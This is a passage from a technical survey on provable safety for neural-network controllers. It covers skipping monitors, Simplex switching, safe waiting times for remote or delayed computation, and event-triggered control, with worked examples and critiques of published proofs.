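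The published proof treats ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h during the whole period, but the polynomial gives the value at the end of the period. Before then, h could fall below zero and recover, as the cart's distance to the limit did in the third section. Using the polynomial's lowest value over the period would fix this and takes little computation. With the 3.2-millisecond periods in the experiments, the difference is probably small.

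The experiments simulated a microgrid, a small local power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons controlled the solar panels' output voltage, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts. The baseline was a droop controller, a simple proportional rule common in power systems.

To test how early the baseline takes over, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The baseline took over after 127.4 steps on average, when the voltage was 0.46 per cent below its limit. Without the switch, the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2 steps, only about three steps later.

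In 100 ordinary runs, the network brought the voltage close to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the baseline, and the decision module never intervened. Damare and colleagues then searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the network's input that would make it fail, and found five. In all five, the network alone broke the voltage limit, and Bb-Simplex prevented the violation.

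Bb-Simplex leaves out the network for a different reason than the skipping monitor does. The monitor allows skips well inside the safe set but requires the controller to run near the edge, so that controller needs a safety proof. Bb-Simplex uses the network well inside the set and switches to a baseline controller near the edge, so only the baseline needs a proof. This saves no computing time while the network is in control, because the network must produce each command before the decision module can test it.

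The same test can still support skipping because it works for any command, including zero. If zero input passes, the loop can skip the network for one period and rely on the baseline afterwards. In the running example, with −0.7x as the baseline, h = 1 − x², a first-degree Taylor polynomial and [−1, 1] as the box, the test permits a skip up to |x| = 0.818. The exact limit without disturbances is 0.833, so the approximation is only slightly conservative. But Bb-Simplex does not account for disturbances, and a disturbance of 0.1 lowers the true limit to 0.75. A skip at 0.8 would pass the test and could take the state to 1.06.

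The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. Damare and colleagues require that h, at its present rate of change, would stay non-negative for m more periods, and they apply a similar test to the box. This rule doesn't affect safety, so it needs no proof. In the five difficult cases, raising m from 2 to 4 lengthened the baseline's average time in control from 8 steps to 18. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead sets a minimum time under the trusted controller to prevent instability from rapid switching.

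### Are the checks too cautious, and do they work beyond small linear plants?

A monitor that uses a small invariant set permits skips in fewer states. In the running example, [−0.2, 0.2] is also invariant while the network runs, but a monitor that used this set would permit a skip only up to |x| = 0.083, although skipping is safe up to |x| = 0.75. Overstating the disturbance also lowers the threshold, which falls from 0.75 to 0.67 if the bound is 0.2 instead of 0.1.

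Simplex checks can also be too cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that Taylor-based conditions take little compute to evaluate but become too cautious when the barrier function itself is restrictive. Using a fixed ellipsoid to describe the states from which the trusted controller can recover also takes little compute, but it is too cautious for nonlinear plants.

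*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates, from inside and from outside, the largest set in which some choice of permitted inputs can keep the state forever. The neural network in these systems is part of the plant model, not the controller. If a skip could take the state out of the outer approximation, no controller could guarantee a recovery, so forbidding that skip is not too cautious.

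Huang and colleagues need a linear plant for their formula for B(S), but their induction does not use linearity. For a nonlinear plant, a reachability tool can instead enclose the result of one zero-input step, which involves no controller network. *Stability and Safety through Event-Triggered Intermittent Control* (2022) handles nonlinear plants differently, using Lyapunov and barrier functions to decide when control is necessary. It allows the Lyapunov function to rise while the input is zero, and it applies the method to a spacecraft's orbit.

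The number of state variables is a harder limit. Both cruise-control models and the oscillator have only two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with more variables, because the polynomial approximation becomes less accurate and the search for an invariant set becomes much slower. The microgrid model has ten, but its proof covers the simple baseline, not the network.

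Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, offer a newer way to find an invariant set for a network controller that already exists and must not change. A box is the easiest shape for a verifier to handle, but the invariant sets of nonlinear loops are rarely boxes. Song and colleagues therefore change the coordinates to suit the box:

1. Fix a cube in a new coordinate system.
2. Train an invertible network T, which converts states to the new coordinates and back, until the loop appears to keep every point of the cube inside it. The training simulates a few steps from many points, with extra attention to the boundary and to points that leave the cube.
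3. Ask α,β-CROWN to prove that one step of the loop takes the whole cube into itself.

If the verifier succeeds, the states that T maps into the cube form an invariant set of the original loop. The proof does not depend on the training in the second step being correct, so mistakes there can only make the verifier fail.

Song and colleagues found invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems. The comparison method found none, but they had adapted it from a related problem in which the controller and the proof are trained together. Their model has no disturbance, and the sets cover only the moments when the controller updates. For the time between updates, they either add a bound on how far the state can move or suggest ignoring this movement in practice when the control period is short enough. A strict proof must account for the movement, especially if the loop lengthens the time between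 updates.

One more query to the verifier could turn such a set into a strengthened safe set. The verifier would have to prove that every point in some smaller cube moves into the original cube after one step with zero input. The loop could then skip its network whenever T maps the current state into the smaller cube.

### When does the check cost more than the network?

The monitor and rule run at every step, so they save computing time only if

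(share of steps skipped) × (time for one controller run) > (time for the monitor and rule).

With the times that Huang and colleagues measured, skipping saves computing time overall if the loop skips more than one step in six. But they skipped a slow optimiser, and a neural network can be much faster. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network that imitates a robust predictive controller for a plant with four state variables cut the average computing time from 20.73 milliseconds to 0.59, with no violations in 100 simulated runs. A monitor and learned rule that take 20 milliseconds would take far longer than running this network, even if the loop skipped it at every step.

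Most of those 20 milliseconds may be unnecessary. In the running example, the monitor makes one comparison, |x| ≤ 0.75, and for a linear plant with a few variables it checks a short list of linear inequalities. A simple rule that always skips when permitted adds almost no computing time to this, although it saved less fuel than the learned rule in the cruise-control test. The sets of Song and colleagues take more computation to check, because each check requires running T. If T is about as large as the controller, skipping saves no computing time, but it can still save actuator energy.

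## How long can the loop wait for the network?

Huang and colleagues' monitor checks only one step ahead, so the loop has to measure the state and check it again before every skip. If a check shows that the loop can do without the network for several steps, the loop can give the processor to another task for a fixed time, or send the network's work to a remote computer and wait for the answer.

The safe waiting time is the longest time the loop can go without a new network output, from a given state, and still be provably safe. A designer can compute it by repeating the one-step construction. Let S be the invariant set, and let B(Z) be the set of all states from which one step with the skip input ends in the set Z, whatever the disturbance. Then define

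S₀ = S and Sₖ = B(Sₖ₋₁) ∩ S.

S₁ is the strengthened safe set, and k skips in a row are safe from every state in Sₖ. From a state in S₃, for example, the first skip leads into S₂, the second into S₁ and the third into S, where the network can take over again.

For the running example with zero input, repeating the calculation that gave the threshold of 0.75 produces the following limits.

| Skips in a row | Largest permitted \|x\| |
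|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 0.103 |
| 6 | 0.002 |
| 7 | None |

A single formula gives the same numbers. Under the worst disturbance, a skip turns |x| into 1.2|x| + 0.1, so the quantity |x| + 0.5 grows by exactly 20 per cent. It may not exceed 1.5, so k skips are safe if

1.2ᵏ (|x| + 0.5) ≤ 1.5.

Seven skips are never safe because the disturbance alone can take the state from 0 to 1.29.

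At run time, the loop measures x and looks up the maximum number of skips in the table. At x = 0.3 the maximum is three, so the network must run again after at most three control periods. The table assumes the worst disturbance at every step, so a loop that measures again while waiting can often wait longer. At x = 0.5 the table allows two skips, but if there is no disturbance, the state after them is only 0.72 and a third skip is safe. A new measurement never shortens the wait, because a skip from Sₖ always ends in Sₖ₋₁.

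The network also needs a fresh measurement when it runs again. From x = 0.36, three skips can take the state to 0.986. A command computed from that state brings it back to 0.593 or less. If the network instead starts computing at the beginning of the wait, it uses x = 0.36 and outputs −0.252, and the next state can be 1.03. A loop that waits for a slow network therefore needs some way to correct the outdated command.

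### Why the last state is not enough

The definition of Sₖ intersects with S at every stage, so the state stays inside S after every skip, not just the last. The running example cannot show why this matters, because its worst-case state moves outwards at every skip.

Suppose instead that a weight on a spring is safe while it is within a distance of 1 from its rest position. With zero input, it swings back and forth once every eight control periods. It starts at 0.8 and moves outwards fast enough to reach 1.13 after one period. After two periods it is back at 0.8 and moving inwards. A rule that checked only the state after two skips would permit both, although the weight is outside the safe range after the first. With a strong enough actuator, the network could have kept the weight within that range, so the starting state may well belong to S.

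A designer could intersect with the whole safe set instead of S, as long as the last state is in S. This permits longer waits, but if an answer arrives early, the state may be outside S, where the network has no guarantee.

### Skipping control jobs to free the processor

*Cross-Layer Adaptation with Safety-Assured Proactive Task Job Skipping* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses such sets to share one processor core among many tasks. Each run of a task is a job. If one controller temporarily needs to run more often, the core may not have time for every job, and an adapter program then looks for jobs to skip.

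The adapter has to know how many jobs a controller can skip in a given stretch, in any order. Wang and colleagues write X(m,K) for the states from which the plant stays in the invariant set for K steps if the controller skips at most m of them. They compute these sets one step at a time:

X(m,K) = M(X(m−1,K−1)) ∩ H(X(m,K−1)).

Here M(Z) contains the states in Z from which skipping a job ends in Z, and H(Z) contains the states in Z from which running the controller ends in Z. The first term covers the case where the controller skips the next job and has one fewer skip left, and the second covers the case where it runs.

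In the running example, X(2,3) is the set |x| ≤ 0.542, although no starting state was safe under a (2,3) constraint. The constraint allows two misses in every three steps forever, while X(2,3) covers only the next three steps. If the controller runs once and is then skipped twice, the state can end at 0.754, and the next check will forbid another skip until the controller has run.

Before each stretch of work, the adapter goes through the following steps.

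1. Assume that no task skips anything. Simulate the schedule with each task's longest running time, until the core has no work left.
2. If a job would miss its deadline, choose a job to skip. It must be part of the uninterrupted stretch of work that delays the late job, and its task must have skips left. For the controllers, the measured state determines how many. Other tasks have fixed (m,K) constraints.
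3. Repeat until all remaining jobs meet their deadlines. If no job is left to skip, move a higher-priority task below the late one and try again.
4. If this fails too, switch to the backup configuration.

In the backup configuration, every controller runs at its longest period and skips no jobs. The designer proves beforehand that all jobs meet their deadlines in this configuration, whatever their relative timing. The designer also proves that each controller has an invariant set at its longest period. Its sets for shorter periods must lie inside that set, so the plant is always in a state that the backup can handle. The system switches to the backup only when the core has no unfinished work, so earlier jobs cannot delay the backup's first ones.

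Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot car with an arm and a rotating camera. Three controllers shared the core with seven other tasks, which took up 72.7 per cent of its time. The three controllers' periods could be combined in 168 ways. Without using the state, the SAW tool could prove the cruise and arm controllers safe only if they never skipped. Two scheduling methods that relied on those results could handle only 11 combinations between them. With the state-based check and a camera period of 0.3 seconds, the robot achieved the requested periods almost all the time, provided the cruise controller's period was at least 0.4 seconds.

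A second test used Webots, a robot simulator with its own physics engine. The team treated the difference between the simulator and their linear model as an extra disturbance. The controllers stayed safe throughout, even though the requested periods would have needed more processing time than the core had.

| Arm control period | Processor time needed | Requested periods achieved, with skipping | Without skipping |
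|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 153% | 8.1% of the time | 1.5% |
| 50 ms | 126% | 96.7% | 5.6% |
| 90 ms | 118% | 99.6% | 15.5% |

When the disturbance was 50 per cent larger than the proof assumed, no method could guarantee safety. For one combination of periods, skipping cut the share of time that at least one controller was unsafe from 28.3 to 10.7 per cent. When each method used its best periods, the difference was small (10.6 per cent with skipping and 11.4 per cent without).

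All three controllers are linear. Wang and colleagues note that the approach also works for neural networks if someone can compute the invariant sets, which is the same difficulty the one-step monitor has. Their definition of safety covers only the control steps and not the time between them, which can be as long as 1.5 seconds for the cruise controller.

### Waiting for a remote computer

*EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where the skipped controller is a neural network. Its simulated car saves energy by sending camera data to a nearby server, which evaluates the network and returns a command. The car holds its last command while it waits.

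The car first computes how long it can safely hold that command. The calculation uses a barrier function h that depends on the car's distance from an obstacle and its direction of travel. The safe waiting time ν is the solution of

√2 · L_h · |f(x, u)| · ν · e^(L_f ν) = h(x),

where x is the last known state, u is the held command and |f(x, u)| is the speed at which the state is changing now. L_f limits how much that speed can change as the state moves, so the state can travel at most |f(x, u)| ν e^(L_f ν) in time ν. L_h is the most that h can change per unit of distance. The left side is therefore an upper bound on the fall in h, and the wait ends when this bound equals the present value of h. Unlike the sampled-data margin ν₀, the formula uses the present speed, which allows a longer wait when the state is changing slowly.

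The car converts ν to control periods and rounds down, then subtracts one because its state estimate is already one period old. To save energy, it can read the result from a small table instead of solving the equation.

In the running example with h = 1 − x², L_h is 2, L_f is 0.182 and the factor √2 is unnecessary. If the network has just run at x = 0.1, the formula gives 4.65 periods, which becomes 3 after rounding and subtraction, although without disturbances the held command would be safe for 9.2 periods. At x = 0.5 the formula gives 1.3 periods, which becomes 0, so the loop would never use the remote computer there.

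At x = 0 the command and the speed are both zero, so the formula sets no limit on the wait, but with the example's disturbance the true limit is six periods. Odema and colleagues assume an exact vehicle model and an exact state, so for a real car the speed term would need an allowance for disturbances.

One remote evaluation proceeds as follows.

1. The car takes a state estimate that it computed on board in the previous period. A controller shield, which replaces unsafe steering commands with safe ones, corrects the command that the car is about to hold. The car then computes the maximum wait.
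2. If the maximum is at least one period and the server will probably answer in time, the car sends its data. It predicts the response time from the last five, and a bad prediction wastes energy without affecting safety.
3. If the answer arrives in time, the car applies it.
4. If the wait expires first, the car keeps the old command for one more period while its own hardware evaluates the network.

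Even after the server answers successfully, the car runs its networks on board once before the next remote evaluation. This gives the shield and the timer a recent state, and the shield can correct commands that the server computed from old camera data.

The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians along a 100-metre track. The largest network was an image recogniser that took about 16 milliseconds on the car's hardware, and the control period was 20 milliseconds. Each setting had 35 runs.

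| | Runs without collision, pedestrians near planned positions | With pedestrians displaced further |
|---|---|---|
| Network on board, no shield | 65.7% | 22.9% |
| Network on board, with shield | 100% | 100% |
| Remote evaluation, with shield | 100% | 100% |

The driving network caused collisions even without any delay, and the shield prevented them, so these results mostly test the shield. The timer's effect is clearer in the energy figures. Within four metres of a pedestrian, the permitted waits were so short that the car used almost as much energy as one that ran everything on board. More than 20 metres away, it used 33 or 67 per cent less, depending on the mode.

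In the "eager" mode, the car starts a new remote evaluation as soon as it can. In the "uniform" mode, it starts one only after the maximum wait has passed, even if the previous answer came early. With the shield on and the pedestrians near their planned positions, the eager mode saved 24.3 per cent of the energy overall and the uniform mode saved 54.6 per cent. Much of the larger saving therefore comes from running the network less often, not from moving it to the server. Poor connections reduced the savings, and with long queues at the server, the uniform mode typically used 93 per cent as much energy as on-board evaluation.

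A remote computer is sometimes at least as fast as an on-board one. According to *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026), cloud evaluation can be at least as safe as on-board evaluation, even for emergency braking, under suitable network and server conditions. The car still needs an on-board fallback in case it loses its connection.

### Starting a solver before its answer is due

A safety filter is an optimiser that corrects a desired command to satisfy a barrier condition. Most proofs assume its solver takes no time. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for linear plants with bounded disturbances. The solver runs in the background while the actuator holds the previous command.

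The proof relies on the solver always finishing within a known time T. The new command takes effect exactly T seconds after the computation starts, and if it is ready earlier, the loop stores it until then. The proof uses a residual r(x, u), which is zero or negative when command u satisfies the barrier condition at state x under the worst disturbance.

The residual can rise for both commands while the solver is working. Let a be its fastest rise for the held command and b its fastest rise for the new one.

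- The held command has to remain valid until the new one replaces it, so the computation must start while r ≤ −aT.
- The new command has to be valid when it takes effect, so the solver looks for one with r ≤ −δ at the measured state. By the time the actuator applies it, its residual is at most −δ + bT.

The new command will later be the held one, so its residual must also leave time for the next computation. This gives the condition

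(a + b)T + κ < δ < δ_feas,

where κ is a small extra margin. The upper limit δ_feas is the largest margin that the actuators can provide at every safe state. If T is too long, no δ satisfies the condition and the method cannot be used.

The solver starts when either of two accumulators reaches its threshold. Each adds up a warning signal and loses some of its value over time, as in a simple model of a nerve cell. One responds to the residual, and its threshold is low enough to start the solver before r reaches −aT. The other responds to the difference between the held command and the desired one, which affects performance. Neither accumulator is a trained network, and the skipped controller is an optimiser, so the result does not cover neural networks.

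Ogri and colleagues prove that the state stays in the safe set at every moment, including between updates. They also prove a minimum time between computations, so the filter cannot call the solver infinitely many times in a finite period. In a two-minute simulation of a spacecraft approaching a target, their filter called the solver 142 times. A filter that used the same margin but started the solver every 0.05 seconds called it 2,401 times. Safety triggered only four of the 142 calls, but the other 138 also refreshed the command, so without them safety would probably have triggered more.

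A third filter, which ignored the solver's delay, violated the barrier condition for a while, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe set in that run.

### What must be ready when the wait ends?

Each method ends the wait with a different resource, and its proof assumes that this resource is on time.

| Method | Skipped computation | What the loop needs at expiry | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
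| Job skipping | Linear controller | Processor time for the next job, or the backup configuration | The job's deadline |
| EnergyShield | Perception and control networks | The same networks on board, and the shield | One control period |
| Compute-constrained filter | Optimiser | The solver's answer | T seconds from the start |

EnergyShield saves energy but does not reduce the hardware needed, because the car still has to carry a processor that can run the full network in one period. *SEO* (2023) saves energy only on networks that the safety guarantee does not depend on. The critical networks keep running, and their outputs set the deadline for the others.

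More recent designs use a fallback that needs less computation. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a large model ranks possible actions, on the robot or on a nearby server, and the robot uses the latest ranking without waiting for a new one. If the ranking is too old or the link fails, the robot relies instead on a simpler action proposer and a shield, which both run on board, so it does not have to run the large model at short notice.

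In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) consider a car that can send its trajectory planning to a server, and they account for the time needed to switch to the fallback. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules that computes the minimum distance to other vehicles from their speeds, their braking ability and the car's response time. At 20 metres per second, the car travels two metres further before reacting if its response time increases by a tenth of a second.

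While the server plans, the car first checks whether the distance is long enough for the server's response time. If it is too short, the car checks again using the local planner's response time plus the switching time. If this check succeeds, the situation is "guarded", and the server may continue while the car prepares its local planner by running it at a low rate. If it fails, the car switches to the local planner and brakes or steers away. Dehler and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real car. The preparation uses some of the energy that remote planning saves, but without it the switch would take longer and the car would have to stop using the server earlier.

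### What if the fallback is late too?

In the running example, the table permits two skips at x = 0.54. After those skips, the state can reach 0.998, so the network has to run at the next step. If it runs one period late, the state can reach 1.30.

The fix is to count the possible delay as part of the wait. If the network may be j periods late, the loop should schedule k skips only from a state that permits k + j skips. With a possible delay of one period, scheduling a single skip requires |x| ≤ 0.542 instead of |x| ≤ 0.75.

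This covers one late run, but the next may also be late. Suppose the loop requests the network at every opportunity. If each run can be one period late, the loop is safe forever from |x| ≤ 0.75, because the state is at most 1 when the network runs and at most 0.6 afterwards. If each run can be two periods late, the first delay is safe from |x| ≤ 0.542. But the run that follows may leave the state at 0.6, and a second two-period delay can then take it to 1.084. A longer safe waiting time at the start would not prevent this, so the loop needs a guarantee that at least one run is on time between two such delays.

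EnergyShield can tolerate little delay in its fallback. Its image recogniser takes 16 of the 20 milliseconds in a control period, so an extra delay of five milliseconds would overrun the period and break the theorem's assumption. At 40 kilometres per hour, the car travels 22 centimetres in each extra period that it keeps the old command. The car might still be safe, because the timer's estimates are cautious, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

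In the shield's proof, full steering away from the obstacle is safe for any length of time, from any state that the barrier function counts as safe. So if the on-board network is late, the car could apply this command based on its last known position. However, the proof covers only a single stationary obstacle, and on a real road full steering could take the car into something else.

For the compute-constrained filter, a solver that takes longer than T can leave an invalid command in force. In the spacecraft example, a and b are both 0.134, κ is 0.001 and δ_feas is 0.01626, so the largest T that satisfies the condition is about 0.057 seconds, 7 milliseconds more than the chosen value. If the solver sometimes needs 0.06 seconds, the designer cannot increase T to match and would need tighter bounds on the residual, stronger actuators or a faster solver.

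General-purpose solvers stop when their answer is accurate enough, which does not directly limit the number of steps. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact method for filters with one safety constraint and separate limits on each input. With n inputs, it needs at most 2n steps, or n if the desired command respects the input limits. The spacecraft's filter has this form, with two inputs and a desired command within the limits, so two steps would be enough. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) replaces the solver with ready-made formulas where the problem's structure allows it.

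Limiting the number of steps does not limit the time they take. Vreman and colleagues point out that even simple controllers can miss deadlines because of bursts of interrupts, slow memory access or other programs whose running times vary. The designer has to reserve processor time for the fallback and show that no other task can take it.

The job-skipping method comes closest to this, because it checks every remaining job against its deadline. But the adapter that performs the check was not among the ten tasks in the test system. The adapter took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 40 at most on a fast desktop-class processor, while the shortest time between two of its runs was 30 milliseconds. If the adapter shares the robot's core, a job that arrives while it is running will start later than in the simulated schedule. The schedule therefore has to include the adapter as an eleventh task, with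 its longest running time.

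## Can the rule that wakes the network be part of the proof?

In event-triggered control, the loop has to keep measuring the state to determine when to run the network. In self-triggered control, the loop uses the state at each run to compute the time of the next one, so it needs no measurements in between. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of recent advances in event-triggered control*, describe the purpose of event-triggered control as saving communication and computation in networked systems. A trigger can save communication without saving computation, or the reverse.

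A typical trigger compares the present state x with xₖ, the state when the network last ran. The difference e = xₖ − x shows how outdated the held command is. If a Lyapunov function V falls fast enough under a fresh command, it also falls under a held one while e is small. A bound on e can therefore serve as both the trigger and a step in the stability proof.

In the running example without its disturbance, one period under a held command takes x to 0.5x − 0.7e. If the network is skipped only while |e| ≤ σ|x|, the next state is at most (0.5 + 0.7σ)|x|, which is smaller than |x| for any σ below 0.71. The proof works, but the network still runs at every step, because each run halves the state and so makes e as large as x one step later.

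A trigger that takes signs into account does better. Suppose the loop holds the last command v whenever |1.2x + v| is smaller than |x|. From x = 1, the state goes to 0.5, −0.1, −0.05 and 0.01, with the network running at every second step. The state shrinks faster than it does when the network runs at every step, where it goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625.

A self-trigger can wait longer still. Under a held command, the next four states are 0.5xₖ, −0.1xₖ, −0.82xₖ and −1.684xₖ. If V only has to be lower at each run than at the previous one, the loop can wait three periods between runs. Each cycle then multiplies the state by −0.82, so the state converges. But this is the "run, skip, skip" pattern with a held command, in which the disturbance can push the state to 1.184, outside the safe set, so the loop is unsafe even though the trigger's stability proof is correct.

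### Why must events be a minimum time apart?

In continuous time, a trigger can fire infinitely often within a finite period, which is called Zeno behaviour. No processor can follow such a schedule, so a proof needs a positive lower bound on the time between events. Ogri and colleagues proved such a bound for their safety filter.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling*, derive one from the ratio z = |e|/|x|, which is zero just after a run. Let L limit how fast the plant's motion changes with the state and the input, and let l be the steepest slope of the controller. Then

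ż ≤ (L(1 + l) + Llz)(1 + z).

If the trigger cannot fire before z reaches 1/P, the time between events is at least

τ = (1/L) · ln[ (P + 1) / (P + l/(1 + l)) ].

A steep controller makes this time shorter, because its command goes out of date sooner.

For the running example, L is 0.912 and l is 0.7. If the trigger fires at |e| = 0.5|x|, the formula gives a minimum gap of 0.24 control periods between network runs, and the actual gap is 0.69. The positive minimum rules out Zeno behaviour, but the network would run more often than it did when it ran once every control period. To save computation, the gap has to be longer than one control period.

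The bound also holds only if the plant slows down as it approaches the target. A disturbance doesn't shrink with the state as the threshold 0.5|x| does, so at x = 0.001 the disturbance in the example can trigger a new run within about a hundredth of a period. Adding a small constant to the threshold prevents this, but the proof then shows convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target.

Switching between controllers causes a similar difficulty. Zhu, Casau and Silvestre (2025) found that common triggers may fail to guarantee a minimum time between events when the controller itself makes jumps, and they designed triggers that guarantee one. A safety proof for a loop that alternates between a network and a fallback should therefore not rely on a minimum time proved for a single controller.

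### How to put a network into the stability proof

The usual method for networks replaces each neuron by a range of straight lines. To see how it works, take the running plant with a smoother network, u = −0.7 tanh(x), and again leave out the disturbance. On the interval [−r, r], the curve tanh(p) lies between the lines ap and p, where a = tanh(r)/r. If m is the neuron's output for input p, then

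(m − ap)(p − m) ≥ 0.

This is a sector condition. When the network is not running, the command is computed from x + e instead of x, so the next state is (1.2 − 0.7s)x − 0.7se for some slope s between a and 1. With the trigger |e| ≤ σ|x|, the worst case is s = a, and the state shrinks if σ < 1 − 2/(7a).

| Range of states covered | Lowest slope a | Trigger must fire before \|e\|/\|x\| reaches |
|---|---|---|
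| \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| \|x\| ≤ 2 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| \|x\| ≤ 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges. A larger certified region leaves less room for error in the trigger, so the designer has to choose the region and the trigger together. Beyond about 3.49 no trigger works, because even a newly computed command is too weak to overcome the plant's growth.

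Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) do the same calculation for whole networks in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*. Their plant is linear except for an uncertain part with known bounds.

1. Assume a range for the inputs of the first layer. Propagate it through the network to get a range, and hence a sector condition, for every neuron.
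2. Write the trigger as a quadratic expression β, which weighs |x|² and |xₖ|² against |e|². In the simplest version, the network stays silent while β ≥ 0.
3. Look for a quadratic V and multipliers γᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for all states, errors and neuron outputs,

   (change in V) + Σ γᵢ · (sector expression of neuron i) + β < 0.

4. Require the region V ≤ 1, an ellipsoid, to lie where the first layer's inputs stay in the assumed range. Make this region as large as possible.

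The third step works because the sector expressions are never negative for the real network, and β is not negative while the network is silent. The change in V must therefore be negative. Every term is quadratic, so the condition requires a matrix to have only negative eigenvalues. This is a linear matrix inequality, and standard solvers can find V, the multipliers and the trigger's weights in one calculation.

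However, sector conditions do not capture how neurons depend on each other. In the running example's network, each ReLU lies between the lines 0 and p, so the conditions allow both neurons to output zero at the same time. The plant's state would then grow by 20 per cent per step, so no V exists. The method therefore cannot prove the original loop stable even without skips, although the proof by hand takes one line. It would need extra conditions that link the two neurons.

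### Running only some of the layers

Triggers can also be placed inside the network. *Event-Triggered Neural Network Control for LTI Systems* (De Souza, Tarbouriech and Girard, 2023) uses one trigger per layer for linear plants. If a layer's output has changed too little to set off its trigger, the next layer keeps its old input and does not need to be evaluated again. The proof again uses sector conditions and matrix inequalities, which give the trigger parameters and an estimate of the region of attraction. The errors now enter between layers, and the final command may combine old and new calculations.

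Sterlini, Zoboli and Tarbouriech (2025), in *Layer-wise dynamic event-triggered neural network control for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, extend this to plants that combine a linear part with a nonlinear feedback term and have limited actuators. Each trigger is dynamic, meaning it has its own memory. The method is intended for microcontrollers, and in numerical tests it needed significantly less computation than earlier methods.

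The number of layers skipped is a poor measure of the computation saved. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 1,120 weights, of which 1,024 connect the hidden layers. Skipping the second hidden layer saves 91 per cent of the multiplications, while skipping the first saves 6 per cent. Layer-wise triggers also need a measurement at every step, so they cannot free the sensor or the processor for a known length of time.

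### A pendulum whose network runs a quarter of the time

Ma and colleagues put their trigger in front of the whole network, which runs completely or not at all. They tested it on an inverted pendulum with a control period of 0.01 seconds. The network had two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and imitated a predictive controller. The trigger stored unused slack in an extra variable, so keeping the error small for a while allowed a somewhat larger error later.

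They also varied how often the loop checks the trigger. The matrix inequality had solutions for intervals of up to five steps, and they simulated the loop for 800 steps at four of these intervals.

| Trigger checked every | Checks | Network runs | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 800 | 739 | 7.6% |
| 2 steps | 400 | 351 | 56.1% |
| 3 steps | 267 | 242 | 69.8% |
| 4 steps | 200 | 179 | 77.6% |

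The trigger fired at roughly nine out of ten checks in every row, so almost all of the saving comes from checking less often, not from the state-dependent part of the rule. Running the network every four steps on a fixed clock would have saved 75 per cent, only 2.6 percentage points less than the trigger. The proof is still useful because it shows that the loop is stable at the longer interval. However, longer intervals made the pendulum's motion worse and shrank the certified region.

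The self-triggered version predicts the state and chooses a gap of up to ten steps between network runs. From each of three starting states, it ran the network 218 to 222 times in 800 steps, about 72 to 73 per cent fewer than if it had run at every step, with no checks between runs.

Ma and colleagues tried 0.97, 1.00 and 1.03 as the upper slope in the sector conditions. The largest region for the event trigger came from 0.97, but that region lacks a valid proof. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so a neuron with a small input violates the condition with 0.97. The regions computed with 1.00 and 1.03 do not have this problem.

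### Training a network to need fewer updates

The methods above start from a finished network. Yang and colleagues instead train the controller, together with a second network for V, so that the trigger fires rarely. They first require V to fall at a rate of at least V under a fresh command. The actuator then holds each command until

∇V(x) · [f(x, u(xₖ)) − f(x, u(x))] = σV(x), with σ between 0 and 1.

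The left side is how much using the old command instead of a new one slows the decrease of V. Until this amount reaches σV, V falls at a rate of at least (1 − σ)V, so the state converges exponentially.

One training method simulates the loop until the first event and adjusts the networks to delay it. The other avoids the simulation and penalises steep slopes, because τ is larger when the controller is flatter. On the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, the second method trained about 17 times faster.

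Training checks only a finite number of states, so V may fail to fall somewhere else. Yang and colleagues correct this with a projection, which changes the learned command u to

u − [max(0, V̇ + V) / |∇V|²] · ∇V,

where V̇ is the rate of change of V under the original command. If V already falls fast enough, the correction is zero. Otherwise it subtracts exactly the excess, and the new rate is −V.

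This proof assumes that the input adds directly to every state variable. The Lorenz test satisfies the assumption because it has three inputs for three variables. The gene-network test has one input for two variables, so the proof does not cover it. The proof would not cover the cart from the third section either, because no input can change the cart's position directly. The theorem as printed also has −V where the proof has +V, and with the minus sign V could grow. The minimum time between events depends on the corrected controller having a limited slope. The proof derives this limit from the correction being bounded, which does not follow in general.

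In the Lorenz test, each controller had to bring the state to zero within two time units. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Controller | Updates | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for rare updates, by simulation | 20 | 0.02 |
| Trained for rare updates, by slope penalties | 13 | 0.01 |
| Best competing method | 69 | 0.002 |
| Neural Lyapunov control | 1,602 | 0.00000004 |
| Linear quadratic regulator | 2,000 | 0.00002 |

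Neural Lyapunov control also trains a controller and V together but ignores the number of updates. Its shortest gap between updates would be unusable on real hardware. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard optimal controller for linear plants, needed 2,000 updates in every run, which suggests that it updated at every simulation step. The comparison with the best competitor is more informative and shows about a fivefold improvement. Yang and colleagues call their schedule optimal, but the theorem behind this claim maximises only a lower bound on the gap, so a controller with a smaller bound could still have longer gaps.

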